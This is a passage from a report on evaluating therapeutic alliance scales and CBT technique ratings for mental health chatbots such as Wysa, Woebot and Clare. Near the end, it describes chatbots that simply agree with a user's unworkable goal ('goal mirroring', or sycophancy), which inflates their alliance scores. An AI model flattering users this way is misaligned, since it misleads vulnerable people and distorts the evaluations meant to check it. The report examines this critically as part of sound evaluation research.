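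The raters had more trouble with partnership items, such as agreeing on a goal with an app, than with items about their own feelings or their confidence in the app's techniques. The team removed the four items on embarrassment, persuasiveness, boredom and difficulty working as partners. *The Digital Therapeutic Alliance and Human-Computer Interaction* (2020) accepts most of these cuts but objects to losing persuasiveness, because designers build features into apps to change what people do.

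The objection is stronger for LLM chatbots, and the other cuts look doubtful too. Berry and colleagues interviewed one person who said the app could not match a person because "you can't ask it questions". Users can ask an LLM chatbot questions, argue with it and change the plan halfway through, so they may well feel that it is impatient with them or that they and the chatbot are working badly together.

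The finished mARM also lacks an ARM item about whether the therapist influences the client in ways that do the client no good, although the team did not list it among the four items removed. Six of the 19 people who rated the app version thought this item irrelevant, and no mARM item addresses the same concern. An evaluator who suspects that a chatbot encourages bad decisions could add the question back and report the answers separately.

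Snipes, Dorner‑Ciossek and colleagues (2025), in *Establishment and Maintenance of a Digital Therapeutic Alliance*, averaged the mARM's five subscale scores, so each subscale counted equally. Averaging the items directly would give the seven-item confidence subscale more than twice the weight of the three-item partnership subscale. On four items, including one on feeling disappointed in the app, a higher answer indicates a weaker alliance. The evaluator has to reverse these by subtracting the answer from 8, or an unhappy user will raise the average.

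Researchers also interpret scores differently. Snipes and colleagues count anything above the neutral 4 as a positive alliance, while Schäfer and colleagues reserve "strong" for 5 and above. A chatbot that scores 4.6 would therefore meet the first threshold but not the second.

The 24 raters judged whether the mARM's questions made sense, which doesn't test whether its scores predict anything. The raters and the nine interviewees came from a project on early psychosis, so people with ordinary anxiety or depression had no input on the wording. Berry and colleagues call for more rigorous validation.

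*Digital mental health apps and the therapeutic alliance* (Henson, Wisniewski and colleagues, 2019) found five studies that discussed alliance and smartphone apps, none of which tried to measure alliance with the app itself. The paper proposed the DWAI, a six-item scale modelled on the WAI-SR, in an appendix but did not test it. *Alliance With an Unguided Smartphone App* later tested it on 290 users of meditation apps and 314 people in a trial of one such app. The answers fitted a single factor, meaning that people who agreed with one item tended to agree with the rest. The DWAI therefore gives one overall score, and the data do not support separate scores for goal, task and bond.

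The wording of the items helps to explain this. Both "bond" items are about help and encouragement, not trust or affection, and one of the two "task" items asks whether the app is easy to use. In *Engagement With Meditation Apps*, the whole scale had an alpha of 0.85, but the task items had an alpha of only 0.40, which implies that the two correlate at about 0.25. The ease-of-use item also means that problems with the interface can lower the alliance score.

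The Digital Working Alliance Inventory (DWAI) has six items, so it is easy to add to a survey. *Exploring Real-World Use of AI Chatbots for Mental Health Support* gave it to people who talk to AI chatbots about their mental health. The DWAI suits surveys like this, where the evaluator wants a rough overall rating from many people.

The ETAI combines the two approaches. In *Evaluating the Contribution of New Factors*, Ashur, Muench and Baumel reviewed the human scales, wrote extra items about digital programs and had a panel of psychologists check them. They tested the questionnaire on 273 American adults at the end of a six-month mobile program for cutting down on drinking. One subscale covers goal, task and bond. The other three cover relatedness (feeling connected to the program or to a figure in it), accountability (feeling that the program holds the user to the work) and emotional investment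 (how much success or failure would matter to the user).

Some of these parts have more support than others. Ashur, Saar and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring and validating themes of the eHealth Therapeutic Alliance Inventory*, collected written comments from 64 parents who had used a digital parenting course, without telling them that alliance was the subject. About 80% of the parents mentioned the course's tasks, 58% relatedness and 33% accountability. Only 6% mentioned emotional investment, and nobody mentioned a bond. But the course offered fixed modules and videos, and a chatbot that replies might well draw more comments about a bond. These results are therefore a poor reason to leave bond out of a chatbot questionnaire.

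A current trial protocol, *The Impact of Mechanisms of Action on Adherence and Outcomes*, lists the ETAI as having six items. Spreading these over four subscales would leave one or two items for each, too few to trust any subscale by itself.

### Newer scales

In *Development of a digital therapeutic alliance scale (MM-DTA)*, Tong, Lederman and colleagues (2025) developed a 39-item questionnaire, starting from what app users had told researchers. The items cover flexibility, self-initiative, emotional experiences, openness and goals. The team tested the scale on 542 users of mindfulness apps and on 58 people who used a mental health app for 30 days. It was reliable and agreed reasonably well with related measures, though the team still calls it preliminary.

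Bordin's account of alliance does not include flexibility, but it comes up repeatedly in interviews with users. Taylor, D'Alfonso and colleagues (2025), in *How do users of a mental health app conceptualise digital therapeutic alliance?*, interviewed 13 people who had used an app for paranoia and concluded that flexibility was the context in which any alliance with the app formed. People understandably value an app they can open at three in the morning, but it is debatable whether that is part of an alliance or just a convenience. An evaluator who counts it as alliance will tend to favour software over human therapists, who are not available at all hours.

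Both research groups studied apps, mostly ones with fixed content. Xu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Affective and Goal-Oriented Factors of Relationship Formation in the Digital Therapeutic Alliance*, studied two chatbots, Wysa and Youper, which are closer to the ones this report covers. Over four weeks, 56 people used them, and their answers fell into two clusters, one about emotional support and one about help with goals. Feeling in control of the conversation also contributed. The researchers describe their instrument as exploratory, and neither chatbot had a memory, so the answers don't cover how users feel when a chatbot remembers or forgets them. There is still no well-tested alliance scale made for LLM chatbots with long memory.

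### Adapting a human scale or using a new one

An evaluator who adapts a questionnaire written for human therapy can compare the average scores of chatbot users and therapists' clients, since both groups answer the same 12 questions on the same 1 to 5 scale. But the answers may not mean the same thing when the partner is a machine.

Researchers lose much of this advantage if they change the scale as well as the wording. The trial in *The efficacy, feasibility, and technical outcomes of a GPT-4o-based chatbot Amanda*, for example, used six alliance items rated from 1 to 6. An average of 4 is three-quarters of the way up a 1 to 5 scale, 60% of the way up a 1 to 6 scale and halfway up a 1 to 7 scale. Converting scores to percentages of each scale's range corrects for this, but the scores still come from different questions.

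Swapping one word in a scale written for human therapy can produce items that people struggle to answer, such as "The program and I respect each other," which Ashur and colleagues quote. A user who finds the question silly may skip it, tick the middle box, or decide to play along. New scales avoid this problem and can cover things that human scales leave out, but their scores can't be compared with decades of research on therapists.

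The WAI-SR is probably the best main measure for a chatbot that holds real conversations. Many of the objections to word-swapping apply less to an LLM because they came from people rating apps that could not respond to them. The WAI-SR is also short, covers all three parts of Bordin's account of alliance, and was used in the Therabot trial. The evaluator can add a few other questions, such as the ARM's item on unhelpful influence or the mARM's items on openness, as long as they come after the original 12 and are not counted in the WAI-SR score. The mARM is a better choice for a scripted app that does not hold conversations.

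### Reporting the subscales

Suppose a user answers the WAI-SR like this:

- **Goal:** 4, 4, 3 and 3, which average 3.5.
- **Task:** 4, 3, 3 and 3, which average 3.25.
- **Bond:** 5, 5, 4 and 4, which average 4.5.

Her total, the average of the three, is 3.75. This is comfortably above 3.45, the threshold for a high alliance that Schäfer and colleagues take from human therapy. But she passes because she likes the chatbot, even though she is lukewarm about the exercises that are supposed to produce the benefit.

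Another user might score 4 for goal, 4 for task and 3.25 for bond, which also averages 3.75. He finds the chatbot a bit mechanical but thinks the exercises are right for him. The developer should change the exercises for the first user and perhaps the tone for the second, but can't tell this from their identical averages.

Totals are also easy to raise. If a redesign makes the chatbot more affectionate and bond rises by 0.75, the total rises by 0.25 even if users' agreement with the chatbot about goals and tasks hasn't changed. The company could then truthfully report a stronger alliance.

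So an evaluator who uses the WAI-SR should always report goal, task and bond separately, with the total as an extra. But small gaps between goal and task deserve little attention. For a single user, the difference between 3.5 and 3.25 is one point on one question. In a study of the version for guided internet programs, goal and task also merged into one factor. In the example, the gap that matters is between bond and the other two scores.

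### When to ask

The first questionnaire has to come after some real use, because users can't rate a relationship that hasn't started. Schäfer and colleagues gave the WAI-SR three to five days after people first used Clare, then again at weeks 4 and 8. They gave the mARM only at weeks 4 and 8, assuming that a relationship takes sustained use to develop. That assumption is reasonable, but chatbots lose users quickly. Of 348 people who actively used Clare, 53 met the study's criteria for the week 4 analysis and 21 for week 8, so an evaluator who waits a month to ask will hear from a small minority of users.

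Users also need to answer the questionnaire more than once. *The psychometric properties and treatment outcomes* (2024) reports that alliance scores cluster near the top of the scale, that a change in a client's score predicts outcome better than any single score, and that even very small drops matter. A user who gives every item the maximum of 5 in the first week can't score higher later, so a drop to 4.6 could be an early warning even though 4.6 is still a high score.

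Repeated questionnaires that start late can miss early changes in alliance. In *Engagement, Satisfaction, and Therapeutic Alliance With an AI Conversational Agent for Parents*, alliance ratings of a parenting chatbot barely changed between weeks 4 and 12. Alliance may have been steady throughout, or it may have changed during the first month and settled before the first questionnaire. Researchers can also use repeated measurement to test whether changes in alliance predict changes in distress, or the reverse. In *Evidence for Bidirectional, Cross-Lagged Associations Between Alliance and Psychological Distress*, which followed 302 people using a meditation app for four weeks, each predicted the other, much as in human therapy.

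In an eight-week evaluation, evaluators can give users the WAI-SR at the end of weeks 1, 2, 4 and 8, with a symptom questionnaire each time. Evaluators who need a reading after every conversation should use the Session Rating Scale, because people asked 25 questions after every chat will stop answering them or stop using the chatbot.

Message counts can't substitute for alliance scores between questionnaires. In the survey of people who use AI chatbots for mental health, those with higher alliance scores tended to use them more often (a correlation of 0.26). But among Clare's users, those who sent more messages tended to report a weaker alliance (correlations between −0.28 and −0.36). Perhaps some people write more because the chatbot keeps misunderstanding them.

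People who quit are a bigger problem, because later averages leave them out. Clare users who stayed longer had lower alliance scores at the start. The early WAI-SR average was 3.76 for the wider group, 3.20 for the 53 people who lasted to week 4, and 2.91 for the 21 who lasted to week 8. Nobody knows why, since one would expect people who took to the chatbot from the start to stay and inflate the later averages.

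At week 4, the 53 averaged 3.40, which was 0.20 higher than their own earlier ratings (confidence interval −0.01 to 0.42), so the alliance had probably strengthened slightly or stayed the same. An evaluator who compared 3.40 with 3.76 would wrongly conclude that it had weakened. Evaluators should therefore compare people only with their own earlier scores, and publish the first-week scores of those who left next to the scores of those who stayed.

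It is better still to get answers from people who stopped using the chatbot. Schäfer and colleagues analysed only people who had kept using Clare, which excluded anyone who had given up on it but would still have filled in a form. Evaluators can send the questionnaire to everyone who started, and pay for answers whether or not the person still uses the chatbot. Snipes and colleagues offered people with schizophrenia up to $465 in one study of an app and $735 in another, and 94% and 86% finished, respectively. Clare's users got €15. Large payments may also keep people using a product they would otherwise have deleted, so evaluators should make clear that the money is for answering the questionnaire.

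## Checking whether an alliance score means the same thing with a chatbot

Researchers and companies often report that people bond with mental health chatbots about as strongly as with human therapists. The claim rests mainly on three surveys of people who used Woebot, Wysa and Clare, all conducted with the adapted WAI-SR. Therabot's developers compared its scores with human norms in much the same way. The average scores are similar, but they support the claim only if the questionnaire has construct validity with chatbots, meaning that its scores reflect the quality researchers want to measure.

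### The surveys behind the claim

The largest survey covered 36,070 Woebot users, whose average bond score was 3.84 out of 5, according to *Digital Therapeutic Alliance With Fully Automated Mental Health Smartphone Apps* (Tong, Lederman and colleagues, 2022).

Beatty, Malik and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating the Therapeutic Alliance With a Free-Text CBT Conversational Agent (Wysa)*, invited 67,215 new users to take a survey in December 2021, when Wysa still sent only messages written by its staff. The final sample was 1,205 people who had symptoms of anxiety or depression and answered within five days of installing the app. They averaged 3.98 for bond, 3.62 for goal, 3.33 for task and 3.64 overall. The 226 who answered again three days later averaged 3.75 overall, which was not a significant change.

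Schäfer, Krause and Köhler (2025) recruited 527 adults through online advertisements for *Exploring user characteristics, motives, and expectations and the therapeutic alliance*, and reported an average total alliance score of 3.76 for the chatbot Clare. That average covers only the 348 people who had completed at least one call with Clare. The first call lasted three to six minutes, but Clare used it to ask about the person's problems and goals, so users had some basis for answering the goal questions.

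Beatty and colleagues compared Wysa's bond score with scores from four studies of treatment involving human therapists:

| Group | People | Average bond score |
|---|---|---|
| Woebot users | 36,070 | 3.84 |
| Wysa users | 1,205 | 3.98 |
| Outpatients in face-to-face therapy | 88 | 4.00 |
| Patients in group CBT | 26 | 3.80 |
| Patients in face-to-face therapy for depression | 24 | 3.60 |
| Patients with depression in blended CBT | 73 | 4.10 |

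The chatbots look as good as the therapists here, but the comparison is weak. The human averages run from 3.60 to 4.10, so a chatbot could score anywhere in that range and still count as comparable. Those averages are also imprecise, with confidence intervals of about 3.5 to 4.1 for group CBT and about 3.2 to 4.0 for the 24 patients with depression. Beatty and colleagues did not test the differences statistically.

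The groups also differ in who answered and when. Wysa's average comes from 1.8% of the people invited. Some of the others had too few symptoms to qualify, but many probably ignored the notification, and someone who already disliked Wysa had little reason to respond. The 88 outpatients had been through several sessions with their therapists, whereas Wysa's users had been using it for five days at most. About a third of Clare's users chose a chatbot to avoid embarrassment or because they worried about how they would look in a face-to-face consultation, and 86% were lonely.

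Wysa also asked the questions itself, in the chat, so users who thought it was a bit useless had to tell it so. People who feel awkward about that will give higher scores. Wysa employees co-wrote the Wysa paper, and the Clare paper lists Clare's maker among its authors' affiliations.

The 3.45 threshold for a high alliance doesn't help much either. Beatty and colleagues took it from a study of group CBT, where it applied to bond scores, not totals, so it can't show that Clare's 3.76 is a strong alliance. Every human group in the table also passes it, so a "high" bond by this standard is ordinary.

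### Whether the questions make sense for a machine

Akbarzadeh and Akbarzadeh (2026) use the term "construct transport" in the title of *Beyond Alliance Scores*, their scoping review of chatbot research. Transporting a construct means taking a concept developed in one setting, here therapy between two people, and using it in another. The most basic check is whether the alliance questions still make sense when asked about a chatbot.

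The Wysa survey suggests that some of the questionnaire's statements don't mean the same thing with a chatbot. The meaning of the bond statements is least certain, because all four attribute an attitude to the chatbot, namely that it likes, respects and appreciates the user, and cares about them even when they do things it disapproves of. The task statements are mostly about the user's own work, such as whether the sessions have made it clearer how they might change. Users gave their highest average score, 4.40, to the bond statement that they and Wysa respect each other, and their lowest, 2.92, to the task statement about being clearer how to change.

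A man who rates Wysa 5 for respect may mean that it is polite, that it has never judged him, or that it holds him in regard. These usually go together in a therapist, so it hardly matters which one he means. But a chatbot can be polite without holding him in regard, because its staff can write politeness into every message. One Wysa user told it that it had no emotions "yet you go out of your way to help others". It's hard to guess how that person would score it for caring.

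People differ in how they understand their relationship with a chatbot. In *The Digital Therapeutic Alliance With Mental Health Chatbots*, Xu, Lee and colleagues (2025) had 26 university students use Woebot and Wysa for two weeks each, in random order. The students saved screenshots of moments that mattered to them and gave weekly interviews. Eighteen described a bond or a "light bond" with at least one chatbot, and eight described none. Those with a bond compared the chatbot to a friend, a coach or a therapist, while the others called it a tool or a stranger.

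About half of the 18 bonded with only one of the two chatbots, so the bond depended partly on whether the chatbot's style suited them, not only on how readily they formed attachments. Woebot led the conversation and mostly offered fixed replies to choose from, while Wysa waited for the user to start and accepted free text. One student felt disregarded by Woebot because it gave them no choice of topic. Another, who didn't have much to say, got frustrated with Wysa because it left the talking to them.

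The study is limited evidence that bonds are common. The students volunteered because they were interested in mental health chatbots, and the interviewers asked them to describe their relationship with the chatbot, which may have suggested that there was one. The researchers deliberately used no alliance questionnaire, so the study can't show what score a "light bond" would produce on the WAI-SR. Tong and colleagues describe a study by Hillier in which 13 users of automated programs generally rejected the idea of having a bond with the programs.

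Interviews with app users have led to conflicting conclusions about how closely the digital alliance resembles the human one. Taylor and colleagues concluded from their interviews about the paranoia app that the digital alliance is an analogue of alliance with a therapist. Brotherdale, Berry and Bucci (2024) interviewed 17 people with mental health difficulties for *A qualitative study exploring the digital therapeutic alliance* and concluded that the digital alliance needs a different concept. Both teams based their interview questions partly on Bordin's account, so they were likely to find goals, tasks and bonds. Most of Brotherdale and colleagues' interviewees used meditation apps and very few used chatbots, so a chatbot evaluator can't settle the question from these studies.

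An evaluator can do a small version of this work in a week or two. Ten to fifteen users fill in the adapted questionnaire while thinking aloud, and the evaluator notes what they take each statement to mean. The form can also include the answer "doesn't apply to a chatbot". If 40% of users choose it for the statement about caring, the average for that statement covers only the users who thought it could apply, and the evaluator should report this.

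### Whether equal scores reflect equal alliances

Even when users understand every question, the same score may reflect a weaker alliance with a chatbot than with a therapist. A scale avoids this problem if it has measurement invariance, meaning that people with the same true level of alliance get the same expected score whether they are rating a chatbot or a therapist.

A simple model of an answer is:

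score = intercept + loading × true alliance

The loading is how much the score rises when the true alliance rises by one point. The intercept reflects anything that raises or lowers a group's scores regardless of the alliance, such as politeness or low expectations. For example, the loading could be 0.8 for everyone, while the intercept is 0.8 when people rate therapists and 1.4 when they rate a chatbot.

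- **A therapist's client** with a true alliance of 3.75 scores 0.8 + 0.8 × 3.75 = 3.8.
- **A chatbot's user** with a true alliance of 3.0 scores 1.4 + 0.8 × 3.0 = 3.8.

An evaluator who saw only the scores would report that the chatbot matched the therapist, even though its users' alliance was three-quarters of a point weaker.

The intercept may be higher for chatbots. Brotherdale and colleagues found that users expected less from apps than from in-person support. Someone who expects a program to understand nothing may be impressed when it gets the gist, and so answer "very often". The same person might answer "sometimes" for a therapist who got the gist, because they would expect that from a therapist. The bias could also go the other way if users think it's silly to credit software with respect and mark every bond statement down.

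The loadings may differ as well. If the loading were 0.4 for chatbots and 0.8 for therapists, a true half-point improvement in alliance would raise the score by 0.2 for chatbots and 0.4 for therapists. Alliance scores would also tend to correlate less with outcome for chatbots, simply because the questionnaire measures alliance less well.

Researchers check for invariance in steps, using each person's answers to each question:

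1. **Same structure.** They check that the questions fall into the same groups, or factors, for both populations. If goal, task and bond are three factors for therapy clients but two for chatbot users, the subscales don't measure the same things.
2. **Same loadings.** They fit a model that forces the loadings to be equal and see whether it fits noticeably worse. If it doesn't, they can compare how alliance relates to other things, such as symptoms, across the two groups.
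3. **Same intercepts.** They force the intercepts to be equal too. Only if the model still fits well can they compare the average scores.

The available evidence covers little beyond factor structure. In 2026, Xu and colleagues found that users' answers about Wysa and Youper formed two clusters instead of the three parts in Bordin's model, much as goal and task had merged for guided internet programs. But they did not use the WAI-SR, and their sample of 56 people was too small to test invariance, which by a common rule of thumb requires at least 200 people in each group. Wysa and Youper were also so similar that users' experiences varied little on some questions, which makes separate factors harder to find.

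Neither the Wysa survey nor the Clare survey tested invariance, and an evaluator can't test it afterwards from published averages alone. The test requires the individual answers of therapy clients, which are easiest to get by asking the researchers who collected the human norms.

The test can catch a bias that affects some questions more than others, such as extra politeness about respect, but it can't catch one that raises every score equally, as in the example. If users hold the chatbot to a lower standard and score all 12 questions 0.6 points higher, no question stands out. The model will treat the intercepts as equal and, with a loading of 0.8, attribute the extra 0.6 points to an alliance that is 0.75 points stronger. It will therefore estimate the users' true alliance at 3.75 instead of 3.0.

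To detect whether chatbot users and therapy clients rate alliance by different standards, an evaluator needs something outside the questionnaire. One option is a vignette, a short description of a person and a helper who agree on a goal but keep misunderstanding each other. Both groups rate the relationship in the vignette with the same questions. If chatbot users rate it half a point higher, they are probably applying a lower standard, so a half-point advantage for the chatbot may not mean a stronger alliance. The chatbot users' version has to describe the helper as a chatbot, since they may judge people and programs by different standards.

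Invariance can also fail between two versions of one chatbot. If a redesign gives the chatbot a human voice and a first name, users may interpret "appreciates me" more literally, and scores could change even though the collaboration hasn't.

### Whether the score is more than satisfaction

An alliance score could be consistent and comparable across groups and still measure something other than alliance, most likely satisfaction with the product, ease of use, or how human the chatbot seems.

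Taylor and colleagues insist that alliance differs from satisfaction with a digital product, which researchers can measure with the User Experience Questionnaire. The questionnaire covers, for instance, how attractive and easy to use people find the product. In practice, alliance and satisfaction may be hard to separate. In Xu and colleagues' four-week study, trust and satisfaction rose along with emotional support and practical help rather than acting as independent causes of the relationship. The researchers interpret them as results of a good interaction. If that is right, alliance and satisfaction should correlate highly, and evaluators have to ask how high a correlation would suggest that the two scores measure the same thing.

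Suppose that alliance and satisfaction correlate at 0.75 among a chatbot's users. Random error in the answers to both questionnaires hides some of the true relationship. To correct for this, the evaluator divides the correlation by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities. If Cronbach's alpha is 0.90 for alliance and 0.80 for satisfaction, the corrected correlation is 0.75 / √(0.90 × 0.80), or about 0.88. By a common rule of thumb, a value above about 0.85 suggests that two questionnaires measure nearly the same thing. This chatbot's alliance score would then mostly measure satisfaction.

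The check needs a fairly large sample. Clare's researchers gave people both questionnaires at weeks 4 and 8, when few users were left. With the 53 people analysed at week 4, an observed correlation of 0.75 has a confidence interval of about 0.60 to 0.85, even before the correction.

Evaluators also need to ask separately how human the chatbot seems, because people may give high bond scores to anything that talks like a person. Beatty and colleagues looked for bonding in Wysa transcripts by searching for phrases such as "thank you" and for users who addressed Wysa as "you" or by name. They found expressions of gratitude from 212 users and signs of personification from 87. But people thank chatbots out of habit, and "you" and the chatbot's name are almost the only ways to address one. Messages such as one calling Wysa "the only person that helps me" are better evidence that some users bonded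 strongly, but they don't show how many did.

A more active check is to damage one part of the alliance on purpose. The evaluator gives some volunteers, who know they are testing software, a version of the chatbot that keeps returning to a goal they didn't choose. Their goal scores should fall clearly, while their bond scores might fall less. If all three scores stay the same, the questionnaire isn't measuring whether the chatbot and the user are working towards the same goal.

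### Whether the score predicts anything

If alliance scores measure the same quality with a chatbot as with a human therapist, they should predict improvement about as well, with a correlation between 0.2 and 0.3. Few studies have tested this, and most of those involved apps without a real conversation.

Tong and colleagues found only two studies of fully automated apps that tested whether alliance predicts outcome, and the results conflict. In the meditation app trial with 314 people, alliance scores in weeks 1 and 2 did not predict distress at the end. Scores in weeks 3 and 4 predicted it weakly. People whose alliance was one standard deviation higher ended 0.17 standard deviations less distressed for week 3 scores and 0.13 for week 4 scores. In a trial of myCompass, an app for people with mild to moderate symptoms, alliance among 90 users was unrelated to outcome but correlated with how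 much they used the app (0.32 to 0.38).

The myCompass result leaves open whether alliance with software matters, because a study of 90 people has only slightly better than an even chance of detecting a correlation of 0.22, the planning figure from recent human studies. It does show that alliance scores can track use without tracking improvement, so a company shouldn't present a correlation with use as evidence of benefit. The link with use is also inconsistent. In *Exploring Real-World Use of AI Chatbots for Mental Health Support*, people with higher alliance scores used chatbots more often but did not have longer sessions.

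The parts of the score don't seem equally useful for predicting outcomes. Tong and colleagues report that bond ratings of myCompass did not predict outcomes, whereas goal and task ratings correlated moderately with them. *Association between working alliance and treatment outcomes in a mobile health intervention* (2026) also suggests, from the digital research, that task and goal may matter more than bond, but describes the question as still unexplored for chatbots. This evidence is thin, but it raises doubts about the claim that chatbots match therapists, because the comparisons with human therapy rest on bond. Wysa's task score was 0.65 points below its bond score, and a buyer cannot tell from the comparison with therapists whether that gap is normal.

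### Whether there can be an alliance with software

Some researchers think these checks are minor details and that people clearly form alliances with chatbots. Others think no check on a questionnaire can help, because current chatbots can't take part in an alliance.

Malouin-Lachance, Capolupo and colleagues (2025), in *Does the Digital Therapeutic Alliance Exist?*, cautiously take the first view. They reviewed 28 studies, 12 of them about chatbots, and found all three of Bordin's components. Sixteen studies dealt with agreement on goals, 12 with the bond and eight with agreement on tasks. They define the digital therapeutic alliance as a collaborative relationship and emotional connection between a user and an AI-driven tool.

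The best argument for this position is that an alliance can do its job whatever the chatbot does or doesn't feel. Bordin described an alliance between a person who seeks change and another who offers to be the "change agent". If a woman and a chatbot have agreed on what she wants to change, she sees the point of the exercises, and she trusts the chatbot enough to mention her drinking, the alliance has done what it is supposed to do. Malouin-Lachance and colleagues say that perceived empathy matters more than a real ability to feel it. Researchers studying human therapists have relied on much the same assumption, since they have mostly used clients' reports of the alliance and have rarely tested whether the therapist truly cared.

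The review's evidence is weaker than its argument. It counts several studies as evidence for goals, tasks or bonds because the researchers used the WAI-SR, a questionnaire that produces a score for each of the three whatever is being rated. Its definition of alliance is also too broad, since it includes "user engagement, and the facilitators and barriers that influence therapeutic outcomes". Under this definition, a correlation between alliance and engagement is uninformative, and almost any feature of an app counts as part of the relationship.

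Brünahl and colleagues (2026), in *From Alliance to Nexus*, argue that the term is premature and propose "digital therapeutic nexus" instead, because a nexus can connect things of different kinds. They distinguish three levels:

- **Informational.** The chatbot gives facts or instructions, such as the steps of a breathing exercise.
- **Supportive.** It responds to feelings and asks follow-up questions, but it avoids confrontation.
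- **Transformational.** It uses the person's history, challenges them when that is appropriate, notices when the relationship is strained, and renegotiates goals and tasks.

Brünahl and colleagues would classify a chatbot from transcripts of several sessions. They would use alliance questionnaires only for chatbots at the transformational level, which they think no current system has reached.

Brünahl and colleagues' best argument is that agreement means little from a partner who never disagrees. Suppose a man says he wants never to feel anxious again. A good therapist would probably question this goal, since nobody can achieve it and trying tends to make anxiety worse. The two might instead agree that he will work towards going to his job even on anxious days. A chatbot that replies "That's a great goal, let's get started" has only accepted what he said, which Brünahl and colleagues call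 goal mirroring. The man might still give the chatbot a 5 for agreement on goals, and the therapist a 3 after an uncomfortable first session. Sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with users, would therefore raise the chatbot's score even though the therapist helped him more.

*A bridge, not a destination* suggests that users may be projecting qualities onto the system rather than sharing a mutual relationship with it. Shukla, Chen and colleagues (2026) warn in *Relationship-Centered Care* that designers who optimise users' bond with a system may create only the appearance of a connection.

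The nexus proposal is theoretical, and its checklist for assigning levels still needs validation. To show that chatbots fall short, Brünahl and colleagues cite a 2024 comparison in which chatbots' written replies seemed more empathetic than psychotherapists', but the psychotherapists asked more clarifying questions and explored harmful patterns more. Developers can now instruct a model to question a client's goals, so evaluators need to check a particular chatbot's transcripts to see whether it does. The rule about when to measure also seems too strict. Some human therapists never challenge anybody, and researchers still give their clients the WAI, partly to find out which alliances are poor. The questionnaire couldn't detect poor alliances if evaluators used it only on relationships that already looked good.

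Evaluators can test the disagreement between the two sides. If users' early goal and task scores predict later improvement as they do in therapy, the functional view gains support, and refusing to use the word "alliance" becomes pedantic. If users give the same high goal scores whether the chatbot questions an unworkable goal or simply accepts it, Brünahl and colleagues are right about what the scores measure. There are not enough data yet to decide. Until there are, "users' ratings on an adapted alliance questionnaire" is clumsier than "alliance" but avoids overstating what is known.

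### The least evidence to ask for

The amount of validity evidence an evaluator should demand depends on the claim the score is meant to support. A developer comparing two versions of one chatbot needs far less than a company that wants to claim its product matches a therapist.

| Claim | Minimum evidence |
|---|---|
| Users rate the new version higher than the old one | Think-aloud interviews about the adapted wording; random assignment to versions; the same form at the same time; response rates for both versions |
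| Users have an alliance with the chatbot | All of the above except the comparison between versions; separate goal, task and bond scores; a corrected correlation with satisfaction below about 0.85; transcripts in which the chatbot questions a poor goal |
| The alliance is as strong as with a therapist | Therapy clients who answered the same form after a similar period; equal loadings and intercepts; a vignette check for a lower bar; a margin for "as strong" that the evaluator fixed in advance |
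| A better alliance makes users better | Scores that predict later symptom change after allowing for early improvement and satisfaction, followed by an experiment |

The third claim needs a numerical margin. An evaluator might treat a difference of up to 0.2 points as too small to matter, and accept the claim only if the whole confidence interval for the difference lies between −0.2 and 0.2. If bond scores are as spread out as Wysa's, this test needs about 350 people in each group, more than the four human samples in the Wysa comparison combined.

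Most companies won't have this evidence for the therapist claim, and many won't have the interviews either. They can still include the score in the evaluation if they keep their wording close to what happened. For Wysa in 2021, it would be accurate to say that 1,205 of 67,215 invited users rated it within five days, and gave it 3.98 out of 5 on bond questions written for therapists and 3.33 on whether its exercises were helping them change.

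## Rating transcripts for technique and for alliance

Users can report whether they trust a chatbot, but few know what a good CBT session looks like, so someone else has to read the transcript and judge the technique. The same reader can rate the alliance and may notice problems that a questionnaire would miss, such as a chatbot accepting an unworkable goal. Raters have had more success with technique than with alliance, though even trained raters disagree a good deal.

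### How a rater scores a session

The usual instrument is the Cognitive Therapy Scale (CTS, also known as the CTRS). A trained rater reviews a complete session and then scores it from 0 to 6 on each of 11 items, for a maximum of 66. *An evaluation of the effect of an educational intervention*, a trial that trained Australian social workers, describes the scale's two parts. Six items, worth 36 points, cover general therapeutic skills: agenda, feedback, understanding, interpersonal effectiveness, collaboration and pacing. The other five, worth 30 points, cover CBT skills: guided discovery, focus on key thoughts or behaviours, strategy for change, application of CBT techniques, and homework.

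Guided discovery means asking questions that let clients reach their own conclusions, as AB's therapist did when they discussed her fear of going out.

CBT trials usually treat a score of 40 as competent, although the social work trial used 39. Ordinary therapists often score lower. *Enhancing the quality of cognitive behavioral therapy in community mental health* reports that only 2% of therapists in a Philadelphia training programme met the standard beforehand. By the end, 79.6% met it, and the average score was 41.2. A chatbot that scores 41 therefore scores about the same as the average therapist who has just finished that training.

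The total can hide a weakness in either half. A chatbot with 29 points for general skills and 11 for CBT passes, as does a therapist with 20 for each, even though the chatbot has earned little more than a third of the available CBT points. An evaluator assessing technique should therefore report the two halves separately.

Raters need training too. *Relationships between clinician-level attributes and fidelity-consistent and fidelity-inconsistent modifications* describes how the Philadelphia programme trained its raters. They practised on a standard set of recordings with existing scores, and met monthly to rate and discuss a session together. The intraclass correlation (ICC) was 0.61 on 15 sessions that they all rated. An ICC is roughly the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between sessions rather than disagreement between raters. The raters agreed on whether a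 session reached 40 points in 93% of cases, which is possible with a middling ICC if most sessions score well above or below 40.

### A chatbot against 18 studies of human therapists

The most thorough use of the scale on a chatbot so far is *Exploring the therapeutic competencies of large language models* (2026), by Arthur Herbener, Robert Zachariae and colleagues. *Study finds AI chatbots can conduct basic therapy sessions* (Dolan, 2026) describes the method. Sixty-five university students with mild to moderate distress, such as worry about presentations or perfectionism, each had one 30-minute session of CBT with a chatbot. Sessions averaged 49 messages. A second language model tracked the time and the conversation and signaled when the chatbot should move from building a connection to working out the problem, then to an intervention, and then to closing the session.

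Trained graduate students read the transcripts and scored them on the CTS. For comparison, the researchers pooled 18 earlier studies that had scored therapists on the same scale. The chatbot's adjusted mean was 38.1 and the therapists' was 40.3. The chatbot reached 40 points in 30 of its 65 sessions.

The chatbot did better than the human therapists on general skills, such as communicating empathy and working collaboratively. It did worse on skills specific to CBT, often failing to identify key beliefs, guide users towards their own insights, or adapt its strategy to the person. Herbener told Dolan that the variation between sessions surprised the team. That variation makes the average score of 38 less reassuring.

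The gap of 2.2 points is a standardised difference of about 0.30, which implies a standard deviation of roughly 7.4 points. If the students' ratings were about as consistent as the Philadelphia raters' (0.61), the typical error in a single session's score was 7.4 × √(1 − 0.61), or about 4.6 points. A session scored 38 could easily have a true score of 34 or 42. The count of 30 passes is therefore unreliable, but the average over 65 sessions is much more reliable, unless the raters were all too generous or all too strict.

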